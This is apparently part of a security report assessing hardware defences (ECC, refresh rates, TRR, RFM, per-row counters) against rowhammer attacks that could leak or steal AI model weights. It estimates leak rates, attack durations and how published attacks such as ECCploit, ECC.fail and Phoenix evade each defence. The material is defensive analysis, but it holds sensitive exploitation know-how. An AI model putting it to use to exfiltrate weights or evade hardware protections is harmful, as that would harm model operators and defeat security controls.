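Module-level ECC does report errors. According to *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026), the controller raises an alarm called a machine-check exception when it detects an uncorrectable error or repeated correctable ones, and Linux logs the error's type and address.

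In practice, servers differ in how they report memory errors. On one Intel server running standard Debian Linux, Cojocar and colleagues found that the operating system logged nothing and the machine kept running after errors it could not repair. An AMD server did log errors, but any user could read the log, so an attacker did not need to time anything.

### Reading bits from the delay

The ECC version of RAMBleed used the same arrangement of memory as the original, but the controller repaired a flipped bit before the attacker could see it. A read that needed a repair took about 100,000 times as long as an ordinary one, partly because the system also had to log the error. The attacker could therefore tell whether a bit had flipped by timing the read.

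Kwong and colleagues read 0.64 bits per second with 73% accuracy from ECC memory, compared with 3 to 4 bits per second with 90% accuracy on the desktop without ECC. They attribute the lower accuracy to the different memory modules, as the delay caused by error correction was easy to see.

An accuracy of 73% is worse than it sounds, because guessing already gives 50%. If errors are equally likely in both directions, information theory gives the content of one reading with accuracy p as

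1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A bit read with 90% accuracy carries 0.53 bits of information, and one read with 73% accuracy carries 0.16. The ECC server therefore leaked about 0.1 bits of information per second, and the desktop about 1.9. The attack leaked information 18 times more slowly on the ECC server, although some of the difference comes from the memory modules rather than ECC.

On newer servers with DDR4 memory, Kamadan and colleagues found no sign of the logging step that caused the longest delay, but a corrected read still took three to four times as long as a normal one. They recorded the signals on the memory bus and found that the extra time comes from repeated reads. When the controller finds an error, it reads the same location three more times to rule out a fault on the bus before repairing the data. Ordinary refreshes occasionally cause a similar delay, so the researchers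 repeated each measurement.

They did not try to read anyone's secret from this delay. But they did measure how flips depend on neighbouring data, with ECC switched off, in 1,024 rows of one DDR4 server module:

| Pattern (neighbour, cell, neighbour) | Average flips per row |
|---|---|
| 1-0-1 | 136 |
| 0-0-1 | 68 |
| 0-0-0 | 27 |
| 0-1-0 | 49 |
| 1-1-0 | 25 |
| 1-1-1 | 1.5 |

On this module, flips depended on neighbouring data, which RAMBleed would need to work on DDR4. When a copy of the secret lies on both sides, a cell holding 1 flips about 33 times as often next to 0s as next to 1s. With a copy on only one side, as in DeepSteal, the ratio falls to about two to one, so an attacker would have to choose cells more carefully. Data scrambling would not hinder the attack, because these servers also used the same mask for neighbouring rows.

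### What reading weights through ECC would cost

At 0.64 bits per second, reading the 11 million most significant bits (MSBs) of ResNet-18 once would take 199 days, and about 3 million of them would be wrong. Using these bits could do more harm than leaving them out, because DeepSteal's training method would confine each weight with a wrong sign to the wrong half of the range of values.

The attacker could read every bit several times and take the majority. With seven independent readings, the chance that at least four are right is

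Σ (from k = 4 to 7) C(7, k) × 0.73ᵏ × 0.27⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 91%.

That is close to RAMBleed's accuracy without ECC, but it takes 3.8 years. That accuracy also depends on the seven readings failing independently. A cell that misreads a bit because of its other neighbours will probably misread it again, so the attacker would need several usable cells for each position.

Reading in bulk might shorten this. HammerLeak did so and read about 11 MSBs per second, roughly three times RAMBleed's rate. The same speedup on the ECC server would cut one pass to about two months and seven passes to about 15 months.

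However, bulk reading is riskier on ECC memory because two flips in the same word can halt the machine. An attacker can write values that keep most cells in their own page from flipping, but the controller sets the check bits, which can also flip. There is no known test of bulk weight reading on ECC memory, so the 15-month estimate is only a guess at what a skilled attacker might achieve.

### Corrupting page tables on DDR3 servers

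Cojocar and colleagues had to work out the error-correcting codes, which manufacturers do not publish, before they could corrupt a page table without triggering a repair. They studied one AMD and three Intel servers, injecting errors by several methods, including short-circuiting pins in the memory socket with syringe needles. They fully recovered the codes of the AMD server and one of the Intel servers.

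The ECCploit attack avoids crashes by finding weak cells one at a time. The memory controller repairs each single flip, and the delay from the repair shows the attacker where the flip happened. Once the attacker knows of enough weak cells in the same word, they flip a set that the error-correcting code does not catch. On the AMD server, this took at least three flips in 16 bytes. On the Intel server, it took four flips in 8 bytes if the server was set to halt on errors it could not repair, but only two by default, when it did not halt.

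ECC made the preparation much slower, as these times for the Intel server show:

| Task | Without ECC | Errors directly visible | Timing each word | Timing each row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find 265 exploitable sets of flips | under a minute | 4 hours | 6 days | 8 weeks |
| Find the first set that works on a page table | under 2 seconds | 19 minutes | 12 hours | 4 days |

Only about 6% of the sets were suitable for page tables, because the others would have changed reserved bits and crashed the machine. With a suitable set, the attack gave access to some forbidden page in 39.9% of attempts and to a page table in 2.5%. A thief of model weights needs a page table, because a single forbidden page holds only 4 KB. Failed attempts did not crash the machine, so the thief could keep trying and would reach a page table after about 40 attempts on average. Cojocar and colleagues cite a success rate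 of 5% for a similar attack without ECC, so ECC made little difference once the preparation was over.

The result has two limits. The researchers carried out the full attacks on the Intel server, which by default did not halt when it should have. They also tested modules from four manufacturers, and only one manufacturer's modules produced suitable flips. In those modules, about one row in a thousand had a set of flips that escapes a correctly configured code. But in a public database of flips in 14 desktop modules, ten modules had potentially undetectable sets, so the problem probably isn't confined to one manufacturer.

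### Corrupting data on DDR4 servers

Cojocar and colleagues expected that combining ECC with targeted refresh would make such attacks much harder. DDR4 servers have both, and Kamadan and colleagues published the first complete attack on these servers only in 2025.

They tested 30 server modules that Hynix made between 2017 and 2022. They flipped bits in all 30 with a custom memory controller, and in 24 with an ordinary server whose ECC was turned off. Most of those 24 produced roughly 85 to 140 flips per row with the best hammering pattern. That is about 1,500 flips per million cells, nine times the density on the DeepSteal machine.

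The next obstacle was Intel's code, which protects 512 data bits with 64 check bits. Like the toy code above, it has valid words that differ in only four positions, and the researchers found 1,186 such sets of four positions. All four bits in a set very rarely flip at once. Most modules had no cells in the right places for this in the gigabyte the researchers searched.

The code's ability to repair a whole chip makes the attack easier. In 275 of the 1,186 sets, two of the four bits are in one chip and the other two are in two different chips. If an attacker flips only those last two bits, the controller wrongly treats the first chip as faulty and "repairs" it by changing its two correct bits, which completes the set of four. This works for at most 275 of the 165,600 possible pairs of positions, and most other pairs in different chips crash the machine. Even so, most of the 24 modules had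 several thousand suitable places per gigabyte.

To avoid crashes, the attack first spends 20 minutes per row ruling out the parts whose check bits flip too easily, then another 15 minutes testing the rest. On an idle server, it took 2.5 hours on average to produce a lasting false value, and none of the ten runs crashed the machine. On a busy server, it took 10.4 hours, and five of the ten runs crashed the machine. The researchers used the flips to alter a public key in memory, so that the server accepted forged signatures.

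They did not attack page tables. If about 6% of the flips were suitable for page tables, as on the older Intel server, an attacker would need around 16 lasting flips to find one. That would take about 40 hours on an idle machine. On a busy one it would take a week and cause about 16 crashes, which an operator should notice. The estimate is rough because the 6% comes from a different error-correcting code, but it suggests that a thief could copy a whole model through page tables long before bit inference recovered the signs of its weights.

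The attack is specific to two generations of Intel server processors (Skylake and Cascade Lake) and to Hynix memory. AMD processors and Samsung or Micron memory probably use different error-correcting codes and refresh logic, and the researchers left them to future work. Intel considered the finding outside the scope of its security programme.

### Hiding the repair

Bit inference through ECC would fail if a corrected read took exactly as long as any other. The simplest way to do this is to slow every read to the speed of a corrected one, but that would make memory three to four times slower on the DDR4 servers. A controller could also return the corrected data immediately and do its extra reads later. Either way, the times would have to match very closely. Corrected reads on the AMD server took only 1% longer on average, and Cojocar and colleagues could still identify them by averaging 100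 repetitions.

On-die ECC is more promising, because the chip repairs the data before sending it. Cojocar and colleagues suggest that this could hide the delay, though they did not test it. If it does, and the chip can repair one flip per word, an attacker learns something only where two weak cells are in the same word.

If a fraction p of memory cells are weak and lie at random positions, the chance that an n-bit word contains two of them is about (np)²/2. The next table shows the coverage ceiling when its formula is applied to the words that contain two weak cells, assuming 128-bit words and 8 GB of memory.

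| Weak cells per million | Words with two weak cells | Ceiling without on-die ECC | Ceiling with on-die ECC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 (DeepSteal machine) | 127,000 | almost 100% | 98% |
| 33 (median of 40 DDR4 modules) | 4,800 | almost 100% | 14% |

So on-die ECC might protect an average module against bit inference but would do little for a bad one. Weak cells also tend to cluster, so more pairs fall in the same word and the upper limit rises. The survey *A Retrospective and Futurespective of Rowhammer Attacks and Defenses on DRAM* (2022) counts on-die ECC among the defences that are susceptible to rowhammer.

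Scrubbing, in which the controller regularly reads the whole memory and corrects the errors it finds, makes almost no difference. A full scan takes a few hours, while an attacker checks the sampling row right after hammering it. If the attacker waits a full second and the scan takes three hours, the scrubber reaches the row before the attacker checks it in about one of every 11,000 readings. Scrubbing could stop only an attack that lets flips build up over many hours.

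### Stronger codes and integrity tags

A stronger code can stop an attacker from passing off false data as genuine. Codes such as SECDED and chipkill follow simple linear rules, so anyone who knows the rules can calculate which bit flips will go undetected. Lamster, Unterguggenberger and colleagues propose computing the check bits with a fast hashing function instead, so that far fewer errors go undetected, whatever their pattern.

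*CSI:Rowhammer* (Juffinger, Lamster and colleagues, 2023) replaces the usual check bits with a cryptographic checksum that depends on a secret key. When the checksum does not match the data, a software routine searches for the flipped bits and restores them. The design detects any number of flips with overwhelming probability and can repair at least eight in a practical time. In simulations, it increased memory delays by less than 0.75% and needed no more storage than ordinary ECC. It would have caught the false values in both ECCploit and *ECC.fail*, but it needs new processor hardware.

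These designs protect much less against bit inference, because they still repair flips in the attacker's own memory, and each repair takes time. *CSI:Rowhammer* repairs a single flip in less than 20 nanoseconds on average. DRAM needs about 50 nanoseconds between two activations of a row, so a patient attacker could probably detect the delay.

### Retiring pages and evicting tenants

Operators can also use the repairs as a warning. *Copy-on-Flip* (Di Dio, Koning and colleagues, 2023) changed Linux so that it marks a page of memory after the first corrected flip. After the second, it copies the data to another page and never uses the old one again. Typical programs ran less than 1.5% slower, and a fully loaded web server ran up to 11% slower.

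Di Dio and colleagues designed this defence to stop corruption, but it should work even better against bit inference. Finding a weak cell takes at least one flip, so the attacker can get at most one more from each page before Linux retires it. Since about half of all readings cause a flip, reading 11 million MSBs takes roughly 5.5 million flips. On the 8 GB DeepSteal machine, only about 1.5 million pages had a vulnerable cell, so the attacker would run out of pages after reading 27% of the MSBs. Reading even half of the MSBs improved the stolen copy by only about four percentage points.

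In practice the attacker would get much less. The delay shows only which word contains a flip. Finding the exact bit takes several more flips, and the page is usually unavailable by then. A large server has enough pages for the whole theft, but it would lose about 22 GB of memory during it.

Copy-on-Flip has a smaller safety margin against the DDR4 attack. Di Dio and colleagues chose to retire a page after two flips because attackers at the time needed at least three to get past the error-correcting code. Two are enough on the Intel servers in *ECC.fail*. An attacker who tests the cells separately would still lose the page, but one who happened to flip the right pair together might succeed with a single logged error. The defence also depends on the hardware reporting every correction to the operating system, and one of the servers tested by Cojocar and colleagues did not.

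A cloud provider could go further and evict a customer whose memory shows too many errors. Accidental errors are widespread in data centres, so a single error does not prove an attack. But reading 0.64 bits per second causes about 28,000 corrected errors a day, and the attacker cannot avoid them because the attack reads memory by causing bit flips.

The errors also appear in the attacker's own memory, so their addresses point to the customer responsible. This isn't proof, because an attacker can also hammer next to another customer's memory to get that customer evicted. A provider could avoid wrongly evicting the affected customer by moving them to another machine before investigating. Page-table corruption leaves fewer traces because it takes hours or days, but the *ECC.fail* attack also produced corrected errors, which the operating system and the server's management controller logged.

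## Do faster and targeted refresh stop it?

Refresh recharges a memory cell before its neighbours have disturbed it enough to flip, whereas error correction acts after the flip. An operator can refresh the whole memory more often, or the hardware can refresh only the rows next to any row that a program opens unusually often.

Neither faster refresh nor targeted refresh has so far stopped rowhammer on its own. With faster refresh alone, the weakest chips would need refreshing about 145 times as often as normal, which is physically impossible. Targeted refresh stops simple hammering, but researchers have bypassed it on all 40 DDR4 modules in one study and all 15 DDR5 modules in another. The two methods work better together. Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack on the DDR5 modules, but slowed the test machine by 8.4%.

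Where refresh does work, it protects weights against both bit inference and page-table corruption, because it recharges a row whoever owns it.

### How fast would refresh have to be?

A bank can open only one row at a time, and *From Fleet to Lab* (2026), a study of the rowhammer defences that manufacturers use, gives 46 nanoseconds as the shortest time between two activations in DDR5 memory. At that speed a 64-millisecond refresh window has room for

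64 ms / 46 ns ≈ 1.39 million activations.

The rowhammer threshold of 4,800 for the weakest chips counts activations of each of the two rows beside a cell, so an attacker needs 9,600 in total. These take

9,600 × 46 ns ≈ 0.44 ms.

Refresh alone could rule out bit flips only if the controller recharged every row at least once every 0.44 milliseconds, 145 times as often as normal. A DDR4 controller normally sends a refresh command every 7.8 microseconds, and each command recharges a batch of rows. At 145 times that rate, it would send a command every 54 nanoseconds, barely enough time to open a single row.

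The next table repeats this calculation for three published thresholds, using 46 nanoseconds per activation. The normal refresh window is 64 milliseconds for the first two thresholds and 32 milliseconds for DDR5.

| Memory | Lowest threshold measured | Longest safe window | Increase over normal refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3 modules, 2014 | 139,000 activations of one row | 6.4 ms | 10 times |
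| 1,580 chips of several types, 2020 | 4,800 activations of each of two rows | 0.44 ms | 145 times |
| Two DDR5 modules from 2022 | 16,000 activations of each of two rows | 1.5 ms | 22 times |

The DDR5 figures come from Jattke (2025), *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*. His team put a circuit between the computer and the memory module that blocked refresh commands for about ten milliseconds at a time, which also disabled the chip's built-in defences. They then lowered the number of activations until the flips stopped. The weakest of 128 rows needed 16,000 activations on each side in both a Samsung and a Micron module. The average row needed 22,000 in the Samsung module and 21,000 in the Micron. Jattke concludes that DDR5 cells are about as vulnerable as DDR4 cells. The sample is small, partly because each module took about 54 hours to test. The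 chips' own error correction may have hidden the earliest flips, in which case the true thresholds are lower.

Even refreshing 22 times as often as normal is not feasible. *From Fleet to Lab* reports a maximum of 620,000 activations per bank in a 32-millisecond window, while one activation every 46 nanoseconds would give 696,000. The 11% difference is roughly the share of time that refresh takes up. At nine times the normal rate, the memory would therefore do almost nothing except refresh.

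Smaller increases have been common anyway, because a firmware update can deliver them to old machines. Mutlu and colleagues describe faster refresh as a major fix in the years after 2014, when Apple adopted it, but they consider it ineffective and say it slows systems too much and uses too much energy. Doubling the rate on DDR4 still allows an attacker 696,000 activations per refresh window, 72 times as many as it takes to flip bits in the weakest chips.

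AMD still recommends refresh rates above normal. It also advises against postponed refresh, in which the controller saves up several refresh commands and sends them in a burst. Postponing lets an attacker hammer for longer without interruption. Posthammer, a 2025 attack co-authored by Jattke, exploits this from a web browser.

### Refreshing neighbours at random

Recharging the whole memory wastes most of the effort, since only the rows next to an aggressor are in danger. In their 2014 paper, Kim and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, PARA (probabilistic adjacent row activation). Each time the controller closes a row, it refreshes one of the two neighbouring rows with a small probability p. Any particular neighbour therefore gets a refresh with probability p/2, and an attack that needs N activations succeeds only if none of them triggers it:

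P(failure of the defence) = (1 − p/2)ᴺ

Suppose p is 0.1%. For the 139,000 activations needed to flip a bit in the most sensitive chips of 2014, the formula gives a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³¹, which is effectively zero. For the 9,600 activations needed in 2020, it gives 0.8%. An attacker can also try again, because each protective refresh only restarts the count. At full speed, an attacker could make about 700 attempts in 64 milliseconds, and about six would succeed.

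Raising p to 1% restores the protection. The chance of failure falls to about 10⁻²¹ per attempt, so an attacker who hammered one bank without pause would succeed about once in 230 million years. This adds one extra activation per hundred, and the overhead will grow if thresholds continue to fall. Mutlu and colleagues consider future thresholds as low as 128, at which PARA would need to refresh a neighbour after about one activation in three to be equally safe.

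PARA keeps no list of suspicious rows, so an attacker has nothing to overload. It can remain secure even if the attacker knows exactly how it works, as long as the random numbers stay unpredictable. *From Fleet to Lab* judges such defences by this standard.

But the calculation holds only if the controller refreshes the correct rows. Intel built pTRR, a defence inspired by PARA, into its memory controllers. Mutlu and colleagues warn that its protection may be incomplete because the controller has no information about which rows are physically adjacent. Manufacturers often number rows differently inside the chip, and refreshing the wrong row leaves the real neighbour exposed, however high p is.

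### Why a small table is easy to evade

Manufacturers avoided this problem in DDR4 by putting the defence inside the chip. Target row refresh (TRR) identifies likely aggressor rows and refreshes their neighbours early. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), a paper on probabilistic defences, the chip finds these rows either by keeping a table of 4 to 28 rows per bank or by sampling activations at random. It refreshes the rows within a fixed distance of each likely aggressor, for example two on either side, using some of the time set aside for ordinary refresh.

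Targeted refresh works well against simple hammering. If a program opens the same two rows thousands of times, both soon appear in the table, and the next protective refresh restores the cells between them.

A program that opens many rows equally often can overload the table. In one DDR5 refresh window, up to 38 rows of the same bank can each receive 16,000 activations, but even the largest table described in *Loaded Dice* holds only 28. The chip can partly compensate by clearing a row's entry when it refreshes that row's neighbours, though this takes time from ordinary refresh. If the chip instead samples which row is open at predictable moments, an attacker can open harmless rows at those moments and hammer in between.

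Manufacturers kept their designs secret and advertised the new chips as free of rowhammer. But in 2021 a method called U-TRR revealed when a chip refreshed a given row, by using cells that lose their charge unusually quickly. If such a cell still held its data after its charge should have leaked away, TRR must have refreshed its row. Mutlu and colleagues report that hammering patterns based on this knowledge produced large numbers of bit flips on every chip examined.

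### Attacks on DDR4

Several attacks have defeated TRR, and the share of modules they affect has varied widely.

| Attack | Memory | Modules or chips with flips |
|---|---|---|
| TRRespass (2020) | DDR4 | roughly a third |
| Half-Double (2021) | DDR4 | some |
| Blacksmith (2022) | DDR4 | 40 of 40 |
| ZenHammer (2024) | DDR4 with AMD processors | 7 of 10 |
| ZenHammer (2024) | DDR5 | 1 of 10 |
| Phoenix (2025) | DDR5 from SK Hynix | 15 of 15 |

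TRRespass was the first to cause bit flips in DDR4 chips that manufacturers had sold as safe. It hammers many rows at once, which on some chips overloads the table TRR uses to track hammered rows. After TRRespass, the memory standards body JEDEC reorganised its rowhammer working group and added commands to DDR5 that give chips more time for protective refreshes. The figure of a third is Jattke's estimate for TRR bypasses before Blacksmith.

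Half-Double, an attack published by Google, uses TRR's own refreshes to help flip bits. The attacker mostly hammers a row two places away from the target, and TRR responds by refreshing the row in between. Refreshing a row is electrically the same as opening it, so each refresh slightly disturbs the target. Together with a few direct activations of the middle row, these disturbances can flip a bit. A defence that refreshes only immediate neighbours can therefore contribute to bit flips, and this includes PARA if the controller never refreshes rows further away.

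Blacksmith replaced uniform hammering with an automatic search for patterns in which some rows open more often than others, at different times and in bursts of different lengths. These patterns often cause TRR to pick the wrong rows to refresh. The increase in vulnerable modules from about a third to all 40 suggests that most of the modules that had withstood earlier attacks were protected only against a particular style of hammering. Passing a manufacturer's test that uses a few known patterns is therefore weak evidence that a module is safe.

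The processor also matters, because it determines how fast and in what order requests reach the memory. ZenHammer adapted Blacksmith's approach to AMD processors. Jattke (2024) told a security conference that it produced up to 46 times as many flips on one AMD generation as on an older Intel one. AMD replied that susceptibility depends on the memory and its settings, and referred customers to the manufacturers of their memory or computers. *ρHammer* (2025) used prefetching, which loads data before a program needs it, to revive attacks on newer processors. An operator who finds no flips after changing the processor may therefore be protected only temporarily.

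### Phoenix and DDR5

For a time, DDR5 looked much safer than DDR4. ZenHammer's patterns, which resembled those that had worked on every DDR4 module in the Blacksmith study, worked on only one in ten DDR5 modules. *TFL* (2026), a study of bit-flip attacks on language models, attributes this resistance to memory controller behaviour and better defences, since the cells are no sturdier.

In *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026), researchers from ETH Zurich and Google worked out how two versions of TRR in SK Hynix chips behave. They have far fewer blind spots than the versions in DDR4, and the blind spots are spread over many refresh intervals, the 3.9-microsecond gaps between refresh commands. One of the hammering patterns that evades them spans 2,608 intervals, or about ten milliseconds. The pattern has to stay aligned with the chip's refresh cycle throughout, and earlier methods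 regularly fell out of alignment. The Phoenix attack detects when it has missed a refresh command and corrects its timing.

The attack flipped bits in all 15 desktop modules that the team tested, which dated from 2021 to 2024 according to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025). Earlier, with a custom memory controller, the same patterns had flipped bits in all ten of the team's SK Hynix server modules. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports that page-table corruption worked on all 15 desktop modules and that the error correction inside the chips did not stop the attack. In the fastest run, an ordinary program gained full control of the computer in 109 seconds.

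All the full attacks ran on one type of AMD desktop processor. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* notes that the team tested only SK Hynix memory and that other makes should not be presumed safe. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* says the company is still investigating whether the findings apply to other memory. As of October 2026, no published attack appears to have extended Phoenix to Samsung or Micron modules. Jattke's measurements show ordinary thresholds for both manufacturers' cells, so the modules' safety depends on TRR designs that nobody has described publicly.

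### Why tripling refresh stopped Phoenix

SecurityWeek reports that tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix, although refresh alone would need to be 22 times faster. This is probably because Phoenix has to hammer in TRR's blind spots, which make up only a small part of each refresh window, and faster refresh shrinks them.

At the normal rate, about 76 activations fit between two DDR5 refresh commands. Tripling the rate shortens the interval from 3.9 to 1.3 microseconds, so only 19 fit if each refresh command still takes about 0.42 microseconds. The attacker gets a quarter as many activations in each blind spot, while the chip has just as many opportunities per cycle to refresh suspicious rows. The shortened refresh window still fits 156,000 activations, nearly five times the 32,000 that simple hammering needs when TRR is off, so most of the protection must still come from TRR.

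This also means the protection could be temporary, because a better pattern that used more of the available activations might succeed at the tripled rate. The test shows that faster refresh stops Phoenix in its present form on these modules.

According to Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, AMD instead chose Mixed Refresh Mode, a setting that adds other types of refresh command to the usual one. New firmware for AMD desktop boards turns it on by default. The article does not report the size of the slowdown or a test of Phoenix against the new setting. The 8.4% figure for tripled refresh does not apply here because the mechanism is different.

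The update can make memory unstable if the owner has tuned its timings by hand. Going back to the old mode restores stability but removes the protection, so an operator relying on Mixed Refresh Mode has to check that it is still on. The memory modules themselves cannot be updated, as The Hacker News points out, so the only remedies are changes to the controller or new modules.

### Are there enough flips to read weights?

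Bypassing TRR helps with bit inference only if it produces enough usable cells. An attacker needs about 75,000 usable cells, or about one in every million cells in 8 GB of memory, to reach a coverage ceiling of 90%. Rakin and colleagues recovered that share of the most significant bits (MSBs) from ResNet-18.

The published flip counts are well above this mark:

| Attack and memory | Flips per million cells | Memory that contains 75,000 flips |
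|---|---|---|
| Blacksmith, median of 40 DDR4 modules | 33 | 271 MB |
| Blacksmith on DDR4, figure from TechRadar | 64 | 140 MB |
| ZenHammer, the one DDR5 module with flips | 20 | 457 MB |

TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) gives the second figure, roughly 550,000 flips per gigabyte. This is about twice the median, perhaps because it is an average raised by a few very weak modules. The DDR5 module had 41,995 flips in 256 MB. If all those cells were usable, this region alone would give a ceiling of 72%.

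Not all of these cells will be usable. In Derya and colleagues' most productive DDR4 set-up, only 2.4% of the pages with flips had one reliable enough for their attack. Unlike HammerLeak, their attack needed pages with few stray flips, so 2.4% is probably too low for bit inference. Even at that rate, 8 GB of memory would have about 53,000 usable cells on the median DDR4 module and 32,000 on the DDR5 module, which would put the ceilings at 80% and 62%.

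An attacker limited to 62% of the MSBs would gain much less than one who reached 90%, because Rakin and colleagues' copy improved mainly after the first half were recovered. But a server with 64 GB of the same memory would have eight times as many usable cells, which would raise both limits to almost 100%.

### Do the flips still reveal the neighbouring data?

The flips must also depend on the data in the neighbouring rows. Tests by Kamadan and colleagues and by Derya and colleagues showed that many flips on DDR4 do.

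No known experiment has tested whether the flips Phoenix causes depend on the data in nearby rows, or tried to read secrets by bit inference on DDR5. The dependence probably exists there too, because the cells are of the same basic kind and have similar thresholds. Half-Double is harder to predict because most of its activations go to a row two places from the target, and the row beside the target opens only rarely. The secret could be in either row, and it is unclear which row's data would affect the flip more.

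In patterns that defeat TRR, only the rows next to the sampling row have to contain the weights. The other rows can belong to the attacker, who can set them up in advance, so needing many of them is less of an obstacle than it seems.

### What a partly effective defence does to the readings

TRR can also interfere with bit inference when it blocks only some attempts. A flip still reveals the secret bit as reliably as before, but the absence of a flip becomes ambiguous because TRR may have prevented one.

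In the original RAMBleed experiment, a cell that should have flipped did so 85% of the time, and a cell that should have stayed put flipped 5% of the time. Suppose that TRR blocks half of all attempts at random. These rates fall to 42.5% and 2.5%. If 0s and 1s are equally common, the attacker's confidence becomes

after a flip: 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.025) ≈ 94%

after no flip: 0.975 / (0.975 + 0.575) ≈ 63%.

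Without TRR, confidence after no flip was 86%. An attacker can recover most of the loss by hammering the same cell four times and checking whether it ever flips, because TRR would block all four attempts in only one case in 16. If the cell otherwise behaves the same way each time, confidence after no flip rises to 82%. A defence that works half the time therefore makes the attacker hammer up to four times as much, which would take weeks longer on the DeepSteal machine.

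The patterns may also take longer to run. In the DeepSteal attack, Rakin and colleagues hammered rows about 44 million times, spending about 22 milliseconds each time. If a DDR5 pattern needed one full refresh window of 32 milliseconds per row, the same amount of hammering would take 16 days. At one second per row, it would take 1.4 years. Marazzi and colleagues' tests produced the first flips within seconds, but finding any flip in a module is different from flipping a chosen cell, so the time for a reading on DDR5 could lie anywhere in this range.

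### The shorter route through page tables

Page-table corruption needs only one suitable flip, and Phoenix found one on every module tested. On the researchers' desktop, a thief could therefore start copying weights within a few minutes, although nobody has published a demonstration with weights.

Most companies that run valuable models use servers with error-correcting memory, where this attack would be harder. Phoenix's page-table attack ran on a desktop without that protection, and tests on server modules showed only that their bits flip. An attacker would have to combine Phoenix with a way around error correction. Kamadan and colleagues' attack on DDR4 servers makes that plausible, but nobody has published a test on DDR5.

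An operator with SK Hynix DDR5 modules from 2021 to 2024 has good reason to raise the refresh rate. At triple the normal rate, Phoenix produces no bit flips, so it cannot corrupt a page table or reveal bits through a sampling row. Marazzi and colleagues argue that manufacturers must replace TRR in future chips with a principled defence, such as a counter for every row.

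## Does counting every row activation close the gap?

In theory, counting every row activation closes the gap. In April 2024 the DDR5 standard gained per-row activation counting (PRAC), which gives every row a counter and makes the chip refresh a row's neighbours before their bits can flip. Canpolat, Yağlıkçı and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* that PRAC can prevent every flip on any chip whose cells survive at least 19 activations. Present-day chips survive thousands, so PRAC would stop both bit inference and page-table corruption.

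PRAC is optional in the standard, and none of the work described here mentions a processor or memory module on sale that supports it. PRAC also leaks information. A program can time the pauses in which the chip does its protective work and learn from them how often other programs open certain rows, but not what the rows contain.

### More time for the chip: RFM

TRR has to work within the time set aside for ordinary refresh, but DDR5 provides extra time through refresh management (RFM). The memory controller counts the activations in each bank and sends an RFM command after a set number, for example 32 to 80. The chip then spends a few hundred nanoseconds refreshing the rows it identifies as most at risk.

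An RFM command gives the chip time to refresh rows, but the chip has to identify the aggressor rows itself because the controller counts only the total activations in each bank. Canpolat and colleagues tested this with a pattern called the wave attack. The attacker opens a large set of rows equally often and drops each row from the set once the chip has refreshed its neighbours. Each command handles only one aggressor, so the remaining rows keep gaining activations. To protect a chip with a threshold of 32, the controller would have to send an RFM command at least once every three activations.

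With directed RFM, the controller marks a row of its choice while closing it, then sends a command that makes the chip refresh that row's neighbours. The chip finds the neighbours from its own internal layout, so a controller can run PARA this way without pTRR's risk of refreshing the wrong rows.

The cost depends on how the controller groups its commands. For a threshold of 3,000, *From Fleet to Lab* has the controller pick one activation in 150, and each directed refresh stalls eight banks for 240 nanoseconds. At 46 nanoseconds each, 150 activations take 6,900 nanoseconds. If each of the eight banks causes its own stall in that time, the memory loses

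8 × 240 / 6,900 ≈ 28%

of its capacity under continuous hammering. If the controller waits until the other banks have marked rows too, one command serves all eight and the loss falls to 3.5%.

### A counter in every row

PRAC replaces guessing and sampling with an exact count of each row's activations. Extra cells in each row store the count. Whenever the controller closes the row, the chip reads the count, adds one and writes it back. When the count reaches a limit, the chip alerts the controller.

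The controller may keep serving requests for another 180 nanoseconds. It must then send one, two or four RFM commands, depending on the configuration. Each command blocks the whole memory channel for 350 nanoseconds, according to Woo and Saileshwar (2025) in *When Mitigations Backfire*. In that time the chip refreshes the two nearest rows on each side of one heavily used row and resets that row's counter to zero.

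*JENGA* (2026), a study of how defences that count activations affect systems with strict deadlines, explains that each protective refresh also raises the refreshed row's counter and can trigger further refreshes. This should close the gap that Half-Double exploited, since that attack used TRR's own refreshes to hammer rows, and those refreshes were not counted.

### How far below the threshold must the limit be?

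The limit has to leave room for activations that still happen after the alert. The weakest chips in 2020 had a threshold of 4,800 activations of each of the two rows beside a cell. The standard allows a limit of 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the threshold, so a 90% limit for these chips would be 4,320.

With PRAC on, an activation takes about 52 nanoseconds, so three fit into the 180 nanoseconds after an alert. An attacker who hammers a single pair of rows therefore barely exceeds the limit.

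The wave attack gets further. The attacker first opens as many rows as possible 4,319 times each, one short of the limit. About 550,000 activations fit into a refresh window, which is enough for 127 rows. The attacker then opens every row once more, and then again, in rounds. Suppose that each alert leads to one RFM command. The attacker gets three activations before the command and one more before the chip may raise its next alert. Each alert removes one row from the set, so

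rows left = 127 − (activations in all earlier rounds) / 4,

with the last term rounded down. The set shrinks from 127 rows to 96, 72, 54 and so on, and the last row drops out after 20 rounds. By then it has received 4,319 + 20 = 4,339 activations, which is 461 fewer than a flip requires. With the limit at 100% of the threshold, the last row would pass 4,800 and a bit could flip.

This allowance grows only slowly as the limit falls, so it hardly matters while thresholds are in the thousands, but it is decisive on a chip with extremely weak cells. Canpolat and colleagues found that even with a limit of one activation and four RFM commands per alert, a row could receive 19 activations before the chip refreshed its neighbours.

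### Where a PRAC chip could still fail

These calculations assume that the chip always deals with the row with the highest count. The standard does not require this, and it lets manufacturers decide how the chip tracks rows that need attention. Woo and Saileshwar report that designs which handle rows in order of arrival are vulnerable to targeted attacks. *QPRAC* (2025) proposes a queue that puts the rows with the highest counts first. *PVAC* (2026) counts the disturbance each row receives from its neighbours instead of how many times the row itself opens.

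A manufacturer also has to know the threshold. *From Fleet to Lab* puts recent DDR5 measurements between 5,000 and 12,000 activations, lower than the 16,000 that Jattke found in the weakest rows of two modules. Canpolat and colleagues warn that finding the threshold of every row is difficult.

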